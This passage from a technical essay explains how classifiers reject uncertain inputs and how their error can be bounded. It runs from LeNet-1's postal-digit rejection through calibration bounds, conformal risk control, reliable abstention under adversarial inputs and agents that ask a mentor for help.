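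The reply is convincing where the designers can foresee the circumstances and measure how the fallback performs in them, but less so for the rare events that matter most for safety. When a queue builds up, the cost of rejection rises. Under Chow's rule, the confidence threshold then falls, so the machine answers more low-confidence cases. This may well minimize the total cost during a blackout, but it also means relying more on the machine's confidence in conditions that its designers had little chance to test.

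## Rejection as a statistical bound on error

A confidence score need not be reliable if someone checks it on cases with known answers. An operator can count the errors among the cases accepted at a threshold and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. This bound holds for any classifier and any score, which makes it the strongest argument for rejection as a safety measure. The 1989 experiment was not such a check, because Le Cun and colleagues chose their thresholds and counted errors on the same digits.

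### A third set of digits

In 1990, two members of the group, Denker and LeCun, separated these steps. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, they described a "calibration" set of labelled digits that they kept apart from the training and test sets.

Denker and LeCun treated the network's ten outputs as measurements of the image rather than as probabilities, since the outputs can be negative and need not add up to one. To estimate probabilities, they compared the outputs for a new image with those for the calibration digits. If 20 calibration digits gave outputs much like those for the new image, and 19 of them were 3s and one was a 5, the new digit would have about a 95% probability of being a 3. Their actual formula weights the calibration digits by closeness instead of counting neighbours. In their plots, the 0s and 1s formed tight clusters with only a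 small region between them where the system should reject. The 3s and 5s were much harder to separate.

Denker and LeCun also allowed for the limits of the training data. Many slightly different sets of weights fit the training digits about equally well, but each gives slightly different outputs for a new image. They estimated this spread and blurred every point in the plot accordingly, so an output that depends on poorly determined weights counts as weaker evidence.

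The method estimates the probability that Chow's rule requires, but it does not bound the estimate's error. It relies on several approximations and on an overall confidence factor that Denker and LeCun admitted was hard to measure. If few calibration digits lie near a new output, the estimate may be far off. Limiting the average error of all the answers above a threshold is easier than getting the probability right for each image, and exact guarantees exist for the average.

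### Bounding the selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, worked out such a guarantee for networks that someone has already trained. A selective classifier is a pair (*f*, *g*). The classifier *f* gives an answer for each input *x*, and the selection function *g* decides whether to use it:

*g*(*x*) = 1 if κ(*x*) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise,

where κ is the confidence score and θ the threshold. The coverage φ and the selective risk *R* are then

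φ = E[*g*(*x*)]

*R* = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) *g*(*x*)] / φ.

Here *y* is the correct answer, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over all the cases the system might receive. The shares counted on a test set only estimate these two quantities.

The user chooses a target risk *r*\* and a small failure probability δ, and wants a threshold for which

Pr(*R* > *r*\*) < δ.

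The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. Some calibration sets happen to contain too few hard cases, which makes the system look better than it is. Under the guarantee, this leads to a false certificate at most a fraction δ of the time.

Take a threshold fixed in advance, and suppose the system answers *n* calibration cases and gets *e* of them wrong. If the true selective risk were *b*, the chance of seeing *e* errors or fewer would be a sum of binomial probabilities. This chance falls as *b* rises, and the upper limit is the value of *b* at which it has fallen to δ:

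Σ<sub>*j*=0</sub><sup>*e*</sup> C(*n*, *j*) *b*<sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup> = δ.

If the true risk were above the limit, the probability of a result this good would be less than δ. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit, after a 1934 paper. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred it to simpler formulas because it is tighter. For 18 errors in 1,826 answers and δ = 5%, it gives 1.5%, while Hoeffding's inequality, a common simpler formula, gives 3.9%.

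The equation also gives the smallest calibration set that can support a given claim. With no errors, it reduces to (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> = δ. To certify a selective risk of 1% with 95% confidence, the system must answer at least 299 calibration cases without error. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 correct answers, and 0.01% requires about 30,000. Rejected cases don't count towards these totals, so a system that answers one case in ten needs ten times as many labelled cases.

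### Searching for the threshold

Usually nobody knows in advance which threshold will meet the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, called SGR for "selection with guaranteed risk", sorts the *m* calibration cases by confidence and starts with the median score as its threshold. It counts the errors among the cases at or above that score and computes the upper limit. If the limit is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, halfway down the remaining range, so that the system can answer more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so the search takes about log₂ *m* steps, or 11 for 2,007 digits.

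Each additional threshold tried raises the chance that a lucky sample will make the error rate look too low. If each limit fails with probability δ, the chance that at least one of 11 fails could be as high as 11δ. SGR therefore computes each limit with δ/11 in place of δ, which makes each limit a little higher.

The published proof has a flaw in that it treats every threshold as chosen without looking at the labels. Only the first threshold, the middle of the ranking, is chosen that way, and later ones depend on the errors found at earlier ones. Strictly, the correction should cover every threshold the search might have reached. The practical difference is probably small, since neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases and their limits tend to fail together. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the list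 of thresholds before anyone inspects the calibration labels and dividing δ by the length of the list.

The best-known result from 2017 concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses. Using about 25,000 calibration photographs and δ = 0.1%, SGR certified an error rate of at most 2% for the network ResNet-50, which answered 59% of the test photographs and got 1.9% of those wrong. When only the single best guess counted, the network answered 26% of the photographs at the same 2% target. More accurate networks have since replaced ResNet-50 and should reach 2% with fewer rejections.

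In all 38 combinations of network, data set and target that the paper reports, the error on fresh test data stayed below the certified limit. Many of the combinations share the same photographs, so they are much weaker evidence than 38 separate trials would be. Still, the limits were tight enough to be useful. In the 2% example, the error rate on the accepted calibration photographs was 1.8%, so the allowance for bad luck was only 0.2 percentage points.

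### What the postal digits could certify

The allowance is much larger for the postal data, which has fewer answers and far fewer errors. If a single setting of the thresholds had been fixed in advance, LeNet-1's 18 or so errors in 1,826 answers would give a 95% upper limit of 1.46% on the error rate. Certifying a 1% limit would have required at most 11 errors, an observed rate of 0.6%, since 12 errors would give a limit of 1.06%.

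Le Cun and colleagues didn't report how many settings they tried. Ten values for each of the three thresholds would give a thousand combinations. The table shows how correcting for trying multiple settings would change the bound, with a total δ of 5%.

| Settings tried | δ for each setting | Upper limit for 18 errors in 1,826 answers | Errors allowed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% | 11 |
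| 11 | 0.45% | 1.8% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 2.2% | 3 |

Even a thousand attempts raise the limit by only about half, so the 1989 data are compatible with a respectable guarantee, though not with the 1% error rate in the abstract. Whole postal codes require an error rate of 0.2% per digit. The data are too few to certify that rate, because a single error among the 1,826 answers would prevent certification.

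The designer can avoid the correction by splitting the labelled digits in half, picking the setting on one half and certifying only that setting on the other. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* also gives a proof for this procedure. If the chosen setting left nine errors in 913 answers, the limit would be 1.7%, which is lower than 2.2% even with half the data.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Each test assumes that a candidate threshold's risk is above the target, and the designer may use that threshold only if the calibration data give enough evidence to reject that assumption. In fixed sequence testing, one version of the method, the designer orders the thresholds before seeing the data, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one for which the assumption can't be rejected.

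This procedure does not need to divide δ. To certify any unsafe setting, it must certify the first unsafe setting in the order. The true risks determine which setting that is, regardless of the calibration data, so only that test matters, and its chance of wrongly certifying the setting is at most δ. The procedure can stop at once if the order begins with the strictest threshold, which may seem the natural choice, because no data could certify a 1% risk if that threshold accepts fewer than 299 cases.

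Learn then Test guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, that every setting that passes has a true risk no higher than the target. The designer can choose the passing setting that rejects the fewest cases. The method can also control several kinds of risk at once, and it doesn't require the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises. If no setting passes, it returns none.

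### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, represents uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers. For an ambiguous digit, it might return {4, 9}. The user chooses a miss rate α, say 10%, and the method guarantees that the set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. Researchers also call this figure "coverage", but it is different from the share of cases answered.

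Suppose there are 99 calibration images. For each one, the method computes a score that is high when the network's output fits the correct label badly. It takes the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new image, its prediction set includes every digit whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks, so it is at or below the cutoff at least 90% of the time.

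This argument requires only that the calibration cases and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. But the 90% is an average over new images and calibration sets, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular image. As *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, a method that makes no assumptions about the data can give such a guarantee for every input only by returning every possible answer.

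If a classifier answers only when one of these sets contains a single digit and rejects otherwise, the error rate among its answers can be much higher than the sets' overall miss rate. Suppose α is 5% and 1,000 images produce 50 misses. If 800 of the images get sets of several digits, each containing the right one, then all 50 misses are among the 200 single-digit answers, and the selective risk is 25%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns more generally that sets for selected cases may contain the right answer far less often than the nominal rate. Its remedy is to compute the cutoff from selected calibration cases only.

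Even then, as Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) point out in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, the argument about ranks fails if the calibration cases alone determine which cases are selected, because the new case is no longer interchangeable with the others. One of their two methods avoids this by including the new case when it sets the threshold, but it must repeat the calculation for every input. A 1% limit then requires at least 99 accepted calibration cases. The binomial bound requires 299 because it gives a stronger guarantee.

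The difference between the two guarantees is easiest to see in an example from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which extended conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss. The system marks the pixels in a medical image that may belong to a polyp, and the loss is the share of the polyp's pixels that it leaves out. The paper set a limit of 10% and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, within the guaranteed limit, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. Some of that scatter comes from the test sets, which held only 781 images each.

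A hospital that calibrates its system once has only one of these splits. Conformal risk control limits the error on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. Learn then Test and the binomial bound limit the error of the system it actually has, with confidence 1 − δ. This second guarantee is usually more relevant to safety, but it requires more rejections.

Conformal risk control also does not apply directly to selective risk. It requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, but selective risk can rise. If a system makes one error in 100 answers and a stricter threshold removes ten correct ones, the error rate goes from 1% to 1.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their guarantee can fail by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way.

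*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) showed that the guarantee can be repaired if the chosen threshold is stable, meaning that it hardly moves when one calibration case is removed. The amount by which the error can exceed its target then depends on how many places the threshold can shift in the confidence ranking. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration photographs and a target of 90% accuracy among the answers, the estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test was much more cautious and answered fewer cases. The correction is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work, so the repaired guarantee is not quite complete in practice.

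### What the bounds take for granted

All of these results assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The Buffalo digits could at best be used to certify a machine for Buffalo's mail, prepared by the same contractors' software. If the contractors improved the program that cuts codes into digits, the old bound would no longer apply, even with the same network and thresholds. Corrections exist for some known changes in the inputs, but the basic bounds don't include them.

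The binomial bound also assumes the cases are independent, but errors tend to cluster within an envelope. If errors always came in pairs, LeNet-1's 18 errors would amount to only nine independent events, and the limit for a single setting would rise from 1.5% to about 1.7%. A careful designer would sample one digit per envelope or treat each envelope as a single case.

The bound limits how often the system disagrees with the labels, which is the error rate only if the labels are correct. Wrong labels like those in the Buffalo data usually make the bound too pessimistic, but they can also make it too optimistic. If the person labelling a 7 without its top bar sees only the cropped image, both they and the network will probably read it as a 1. The calibration set then records a correct answer, although the letter would go to the wrong town. Labelling more digits in this way would not reveal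 the error.

Finally, the designer must not adjust the system using the data used to certify it. A team can easily break this rule over time by retraining the network after each failed certification and trying again on the same calibration set. Each attempt counts as another setting, like the thousand combinations in the table, so success on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than success on the first. Even when everyone follows the rules, the expected number of false certificates can grow with the number of systems. A postal service that certified 100 machines separately at δ = 5% could expect up to five of the certificates to be false.

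A designer can meet the last three conditions with enough discipline and money. The assumption about future cases is different because it concerns data nobody has seen yet.

### A valid bound can leave little coverage

A system that rejects nearly everything can satisfy any limit on selective risk, so a certificate must also include coverage. For the postal data, coverage is easier to bound than selective risk. The network classified 1,826 of 2,007 digits, which puts the true coverage at about 90% or more with 95% confidence. This again assumes that the rejection setting was fixed in advance.

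The error rate is also harder to estimate when coverage is low, because only accepted cases can be used to measure it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention on scientific questions, uses Hoeffding's inequality to show how quickly the estimate loses precision. With 100 accepted cases, the measured selective risk could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence. A strict threshold may therefore perform very well on a test set and still be impossible to certify.

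Yu and Liu (*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, 2026) jointly certify a maximum selective risk, a minimum coverage, and a minimum value for the whole operation after a penalty for each abstention. If no setting satisfies the limits on risk and coverage, their algorithm returns "infeasible". Their bound uses the observed variability of the losses, which helps when the system answers few cases. In the standard construction they compare against, the safety margin grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the minimum coverage, while in theirs it grows with 1/√π. For a minimum coverage of 1%, those factors are 100 and 10. On one image-labelling task, this raised the coverage they could certify by 22 percentage points, but on another a simpler method did better.

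Sharper statistics can only recover what the margin for bad luck takes away. Most of the lost coverage usually has another cause. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy without rejection is *a*, the ideal system's accuracy at coverage *c* is

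1 if *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* if *c* > *a*.

An ideal selective classifier accepts all of its correct answers before it accepts any wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between its accuracy-coverage curve and a real classifier's curve the selective classification gap.

LeNet-1 read 95.4% of the handwritten digits correctly, so with an ideal ranking it could have reached a 1% error rate by rejecting 3.6% of them instead of 9%. The gap is wider in one of Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments, which used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network classified 93.5% of the photographs correctly without rejection. With an ideal ranking, it could have reached 1% error by rejecting 6% of them, but SGR had to reject 21% to certify that rate. The allowance for bad luck explains little of this gap, since the error rate on the test photographs the network answered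 was 0.92%, close to the target. The network had given many of its mistakes higher confidence than many of its correct answers.

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on the gap, equal to the sum of contributions from several sources. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would sometimes get them wrong. The model may be too simple for the task. The confidence score may rank the answers badly, and a small test set adds random error. A final term covers imperfect training and changes in the inputs. These contributions overlap in practice because a larger model often improves both the answers and the ranking, so it isn't always clear how much of a gap each source explains.

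Many engineers recalibrate a network's scores so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but this usually leaves the scores in much the same order. Temperature scaling, the most popular method, can change the order slightly. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories, it made the probabilities much more accurate but barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because the networks tend to disagree on difficult images, so the average ranks those images lower.

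The choice of score can greatly affect how many inputs must be rejected. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet at 60% coverage. The error rate for the network's single best guess was 10% when the score was its highest output, and more than 20% when the score was how much its answer varied across repeated runs with random units switched off. Either score could support a valid certificate, but using the second would mean rejecting many more photographs to meet a 10% target.

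Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test for whether a score can be improved. A second model is trained to predict which answers will be wrong, using the input and the network's internal features. If it predicts errors better than the network's own confidence does, there is room to improve the ranking. If no such model does better, the remaining gap probably comes from the inputs or the classifier itself.

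Much of LeNet-1's gap probably had that kind of cause, since most of its errors came from bad segmentation and wrong labels. Better segmentation and cleaner labels might have reduced the 9% rejection rate more than any better rule for choosing which digits to reject.

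## Rejection rules meant to hold for any input

A calibration set drawn from Buffalo's mail doesn't support claims about mail from elsewhere, still less about images designed to fool the network. Since the 1980s, some theorists have looked for rejection rules that would make a classifier right whenever it answers, on any input. They don't assume that future inputs resemble past ones, and they accept more rejections in exchange. Instead, they assume that correct answers follow a fixed rule and that this rule belongs to a class the designer can specify in advance.

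### Answering only where all the rules agree

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" at or above some unknown threshold and "no" below it. A learning algorithm has four labelled examples: "no" at 0.2 and 0.35, and "yes" at 0.6 and 0.9. Any threshold above 0.35 and no higher than 0.6 fits them. An ordinary algorithm would pick one, perhaps 0.475, and use it for every input. A cautious algorithm keeps all the thresholds that fit and answers only where they agree. At 0.1 they all give "no", and at 0.7 they all give "yes". At 0.5, a threshold of 0.4 gives "yes" and one of 0.55 gives "no", so the algorithm abstains.

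The true threshold is among those the algorithm has kept, so if they all give the same answer for an input, that answer is right. This argument doesn't depend on where the input came from, so it holds even if an adversary who knows the algorithm picks the input.

The rejection rate does depend on the inputs, since an adversary can place every one of them between 0.35 and 0.6. An ordinary input, meaning one from the same source as the *n* earlier examples, can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the true threshold than every example on its side. At most two of the *n* + 1 points are in that position, so the chance is at most 2/(*n* + 1), or 0.2% after 999 examples. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, add up these chances over *T* inputs and get at most 2 log *T* abstentions on ordinary inputs, or about 18 for 10,000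 inputs, with no errors.

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) defined a learning algorithm as reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "yes" or "no", though it may output "I don't know". They also required the program, with high probability, to answer all but a small fraction of inputs from the same source as the training examples, which rules out a program that always abstains.

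Their own algorithm needed a helpful teacher to break a complicated rule into simple pieces and supply labelled examples of each piece in turn. In their illustration, the rule determines who counts as a taxpayer's dependent, and one piece is whether a person is under 19 or in college. The algorithm keeps every candidate for each piece and abstains if the candidates disagree about an unusual case, such as a great-great-great-granddaughter. It can also identify which piece caused the doubt, so the teacher knows what to explain again.

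### How much the rule has to reject

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no method certain to avoid errors can answer more often than this one. If another method answers an input on which two of the surviving rules disagree, its answer contradicts at least one of them. That rule may be the true one, since it also fits all the examples, so the method could make an error. Unlike LeNet-1's rejection rule, the best rule for this purpose therefore does not come from a threshold on a confidence score.

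If the class contains a finite number of rules, |*F*|, and there are *m* examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage on inputs from the same source is at least

1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

For 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound guarantees that at least 93% of inputs are answered. The bound for an ordinary algorithm that answers every input depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, |*F*|, instead of on |*F*| itself. With the same examples, it limits the error rate to about 0.1%. Removing that last 0.1% with certainty can therefore mean rejecting up to 7% of ordinary inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also constructed classes for which a rejection rate of roughly this size is unavoidable.

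Infinite classes of rules can require far more abstention. Suppose each rule gives "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it, and all 1,000 examples are "no". For any new input, one rule that fits the examples gives "no" because its interval is elsewhere, while another gives "yes" because its interval surrounds that input but is short enough to exclude every example. The algorithm must therefore abstain on every input it has not already seen, and would still have to after another million "no" examples.

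Straight lines that divide a plane into "yes" and "no" can fail just as badly. El-Yaniv and Wiener placed the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true line running between them. Because the arcs are curved, a straight line can always separate a new point from the examples on its arc without misclassifying any of them, so coverage is exactly zero for any finite number of examples.

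That arrangement is artificial. If the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped clusters), El-Yaniv and Wiener's results imply that the coverage for linear rules approaches 100% as the number of examples grows. But this brings back an assumption about the inputs. Without one, any answers the rule gives are still correct, but it may reject every input.

### Learners that "know what they know"

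An agent that explores its surroundings partly determines which inputs it meets next, so its inputs do not come from a fixed source. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) therefore lets an adversary choose every input. Whenever the algorithm abstains, it receives the correct answer and can learn from it. Apart from a small permitted chance of failure, the algorithm must never answer wrongly and must keep its total number of abstentions below a fixed limit.

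For a finite class without noise, each abstention eliminates at least one rule, because two rules disagreed and they cannot both be right. The algorithm therefore abstains at most |*F*| − 1 times. In one of the paper's examples, one customer at a bar always starts a fight unless a certain peacemaker is also there. With 20 customers, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the algorithm abstains at most 379 times before it can predict the outcome for any of the more than a million possible groups.

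Forbidding errors can force an algorithm to abstain many times. Suppose the true rule gives "yes" only when certain features, out of 40, are all present. An algorithm that guesses "no" when unsure learns the rule after at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of a million times. If the rule is instead a threshold on a line, the number of abstentions has no limit, because an adversary can keep choosing inputs in the gap where the threshold could still lie.

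Noise increases the number of abstentions needed, even in the simplest case. An algorithm that has to predict a biased coin's probability of heads to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, needs about 740 abstentions under Li and colleagues' bound. If it could observe the probability directly, it would need only one abstention.

### Seeing the test inputs in advance

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a few errors and gives the algorithm the unlabelled inputs it will have to classify. This arrangement would suit mail, since a sorting plant could scan a night's letters before sorting any of them.

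The extra information matters because an adversary needs to find only one image that the system accepts and misreads, and can then send it thousands of times. Each copy looks normal by itself, so only a system that examines the whole batch can detect the suspicious number of near-identical images.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier *h* on the labelled examples. It then searches the same class of rules for one that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible. If the two disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, Rejectron rejects every input on which they differ and searches again; otherwise it stops.

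This search can always choose the true rule, because that rule agrees with *h* on the training examples. If the accepted inputs that *h* got wrong made up more than a fraction ε of all test inputs, the true rule would disagree with *h* on all of them, and the search could not have stopped. So when it stops, the accepted errors make up at most ε of all test inputs. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, which makes it unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same source.

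How unlikely depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *d*, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the errors and the false rejections are at most

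√((2*d*/*n*) log₂ 2*n*) + (1/*n*) log₂(1/δ).

The error rate is the share of all test inputs, including the adversary's, that are misclassified, and the false rejection rate is the share of rejections among the ordinary inputs that would have arrived without the adversary. For straight-line classifiers and *n* = 10,000, the limit is about 9%. Lowering it to 1% requires about 1.3 million examples and the same number of test inputs. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better on every class of classifiers, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

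The theorem does not limit rejections of changed inputs. If every letter in a batch were in an unfamiliar script, Rejectron might reject the entire batch. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using the method where the training data leave out groups of people, because it would mostly reject inputs from those groups. They recommend collecting better data instead.

They tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. An adversary found one misread example of each of eight lower-case letters and made 3,000 copies of each example, each with one pixel changed very slightly. For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network with a built-in rejection rule. It rejected 21% of ordinary letters, with an error rate of 0.02%, and 24% of the adversarial test set, with an error rate of 77%. Half of that test set was ordinary letters, so the 77% probably refers to the adversarial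 half alone.

The simplified Rejectron trained a second classifier to tell training letters from test letters and rejected those that were clearly from the test set. At a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors. SelectiveNet did just as well when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters rather than copied mistakes, rejecting mainly the capitals and making errors at a rate of 0.8%.

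### Adversarial inputs in a stream

A driverless car must respond to each input as it arrives instead of waiting for a whole batch. Goel and colleagues studied this setting, with some inputs coming from an ordinary source and any number from an adversary. After each input, the algorithm receives the correct label but no information about whether the input came from the adversary. Every wrong answer counts against the algorithm, but an abstention counts against it only if the input came from the ordinary source.

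Allowing a few errors solves the problem of the interval and the 1,000 "no" examples. Goel and colleagues' algorithm answers "no" between two neighbouring "no" examples, answers "yes" between two neighbouring "yes" examples, and abstains otherwise. If it is wrong between two "no" examples, it has found the interval, so it can make that mistake only once. The agreement rule would have abstained on every new input to avoid that one mistake.

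For other classes, the algorithm measures how much it still has to learn by the chance that *k* random ordinary inputs could still take every combination of labels under the surviving rules. When a new input arrives, the algorithm calculates what this chance would become under each label. If at least 60% of the current chance would remain under both labels, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more. A wrong prediction therefore removes at least 40% of the chance, which can happen only a limited number of times before *k* drops by one. Ordinary inputs seldom trigger an abstention.

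Over *T* inputs, this leads to about *d*² log *T* errors and at most 6*d* false abstentions on average, no matter how many inputs the adversary injects. For straight lines and a million inputs, that is somewhat more than a hundred errors and at most 18 false abstentions. But the algorithm must know the exact distribution of ordinary inputs to calculate these chances.

Three papers in 2026 studied how many mistakes are unavoidable when the input distribution is unknown. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proved that for some classes, including one with a VC dimension of 1, errors and false abstentions over *T* inputs must add up to at least the order of √*T*. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, found an algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. When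 the algorithm is set to balance the two kinds of mistake, each grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup>. They also proved that for at least one class, an adversary can force any algorithm to make an average of at least 31 errors or 500 false abstentions over a million inputs.

In November, *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) closed most of the remaining gap. Against the same kind of adversary, the best balanced rate is on the order of √(*dT*). When the distribution of ordinary inputs is known, the paper reduces the errors to the order of *d* log *T*. For straight lines and a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, these are about 1,700 and 40. Not knowing the distribution therefore leads to many more errors, but they still become a vanishing share of all inputs as *T* grows.

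### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

An algorithm that learns from its errors is of little use if its first error is fatal. Several theorists have therefore studied agents that can hand a decision to a mentor, usually a person, and learn from what the mentor does.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), described an idealised agent that keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the best outcome under the worst of them. If the true model is in the agent's class and the agent is pessimistic enough, it will, with high probability, never cause certain kinds of event that have not happened before. The designers need not list those events in advance. A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. Over time it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability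 of deferring falls to zero. Nobody could run the agent in full.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) begin *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* with an impossibility result. They consider an agent that can ask a mentor for help, and score it on its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of its chances in the individual rounds. In general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent cannot safely stop asking if nothing in its past experience indicates which unfamiliar situations are deadly.

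They then showed that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn online when mistakes are harmless, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help and its shortfall compared with the mentor can both approach zero. This condition excludes some very simple policies, such as a threshold on a line, because an adversary who chooses the inputs can force an algorithm that must always answer into endless mistakes near the threshold.

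*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions permanently change their situation, even when the number of possible situations is infinite. As long as the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, both the number of questions it asks and its total shortfall grow more slowly than time. If the number of questions grew as the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million, so the rate of asking would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

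These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. The Postal Service's operators sometimes misread addresses, and an algorithm that learned from them would learn their mistakes too. The mentor also has to respond before the harm occurs.

### When the true rule is not in the class

In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold is 0.55 and someone wrongly labels an input at 0.5 as "yes". That label eliminates the true threshold and leaves only those above 0.35 and no higher than 0.5. At 0.52 they all give "yes", so the algorithm gives the wrong answer with complete certainty. A different bad label might have revealed the problem by eliminating every threshold, but here the remaining thresholds fit all the examples.

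The Buffalo data contained many wrong labels. Bad segmentation is a deeper problem, because a 7 that has lost its top bar and a real 1 can produce identical images with different correct answers. No rule that uses only the image can then always be right, however large the class of rules it is chosen from.

Rivest and Sloan noted that their method can tolerate a small amount of noise, with somewhat weaker guarantees. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped the requirement that some rule in the class be perfect. Under certain conditions, whenever their method answers, it gives the same answer as the best rule in the class, including that rule's errors. It rejects less as examples accumulate.

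Goldwasser and colleagues found that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of both the training and the test cases, no algorithm can guarantee that errors on test inputs and rejections of ordinary inputs both stay below √(η/8). When η is 1%, that limit is about 3.5%. Li and colleagues left open the case where the true rule is outside the class.

### Why neural networks are out of reach

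For linear rules, a computer can check for agreement without listing the surviving rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener's method adds the new input to the examples, once as a "yes" and once as a "no", and tests each time whether a straight line can still separate the two groups. If a line can separate them both times, the surviving rules disagree and the method abstains.

For a neural network, the same check would mean determining whether any setting of the weights fits all the training data but gives a different answer on the new input. Ordinary training cannot settle this, because failing to find such a setting does not prove that none exists. LeNet-1 misread 1.1% of its training digits, so its training had not produced even one setting that fit them all.

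The bounds are also far too loose for networks. If the VC dimension is roughly the number of free parameters, which was 2,578 for LeNet-1, then the Rejectron bound with its 7,291 handwritten training digits would be above 100% and so meaningless. Lowering it to 10% would take nearly 13 million labelled digits and as many unlabelled ones. These are worst-case figures, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones may be good enough in some applications. Their letter experiment supports this, but the theorem does not cover this method.

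Another practical substitute, similar to Denker and LeCun's treatment of uncertain weights, is to train several networks and reject any input on which they differ. But a few networks are a tiny sample of all those that would fit the training data. The agreement rule is safe because the true rule is always among the rules being compared, and no one can guarantee that five trained networks include it.

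## The objection that a rejection rule shares the classifier's blind spots

Designers of neural networks usually rely on a confidence score when they have no guarantee for every input. Sceptics object that the network computes this score from the same weights and image features as its answer. If the trained network misclassifies some kind of image, the score is not an independent check, and a wrong answer may score as highly as a right one.

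In the 1989 test on the Buffalo digits, LeNet-1's rejection rule caught about four in five errors, so wrong answers clearly tended to get weaker or more ambiguous outputs. This doesn't settle the objection, which is about inputs unlike anything in the test set.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, retells a thought experiment known as the "dog-paw test". A dog puts its paw on the drawing pad of an unattended digit reader. The reader should reject the paw print because it isn't a digit. It should also reject a 4 whose top has nearly closed into a 9, but because the shape could be either digit.

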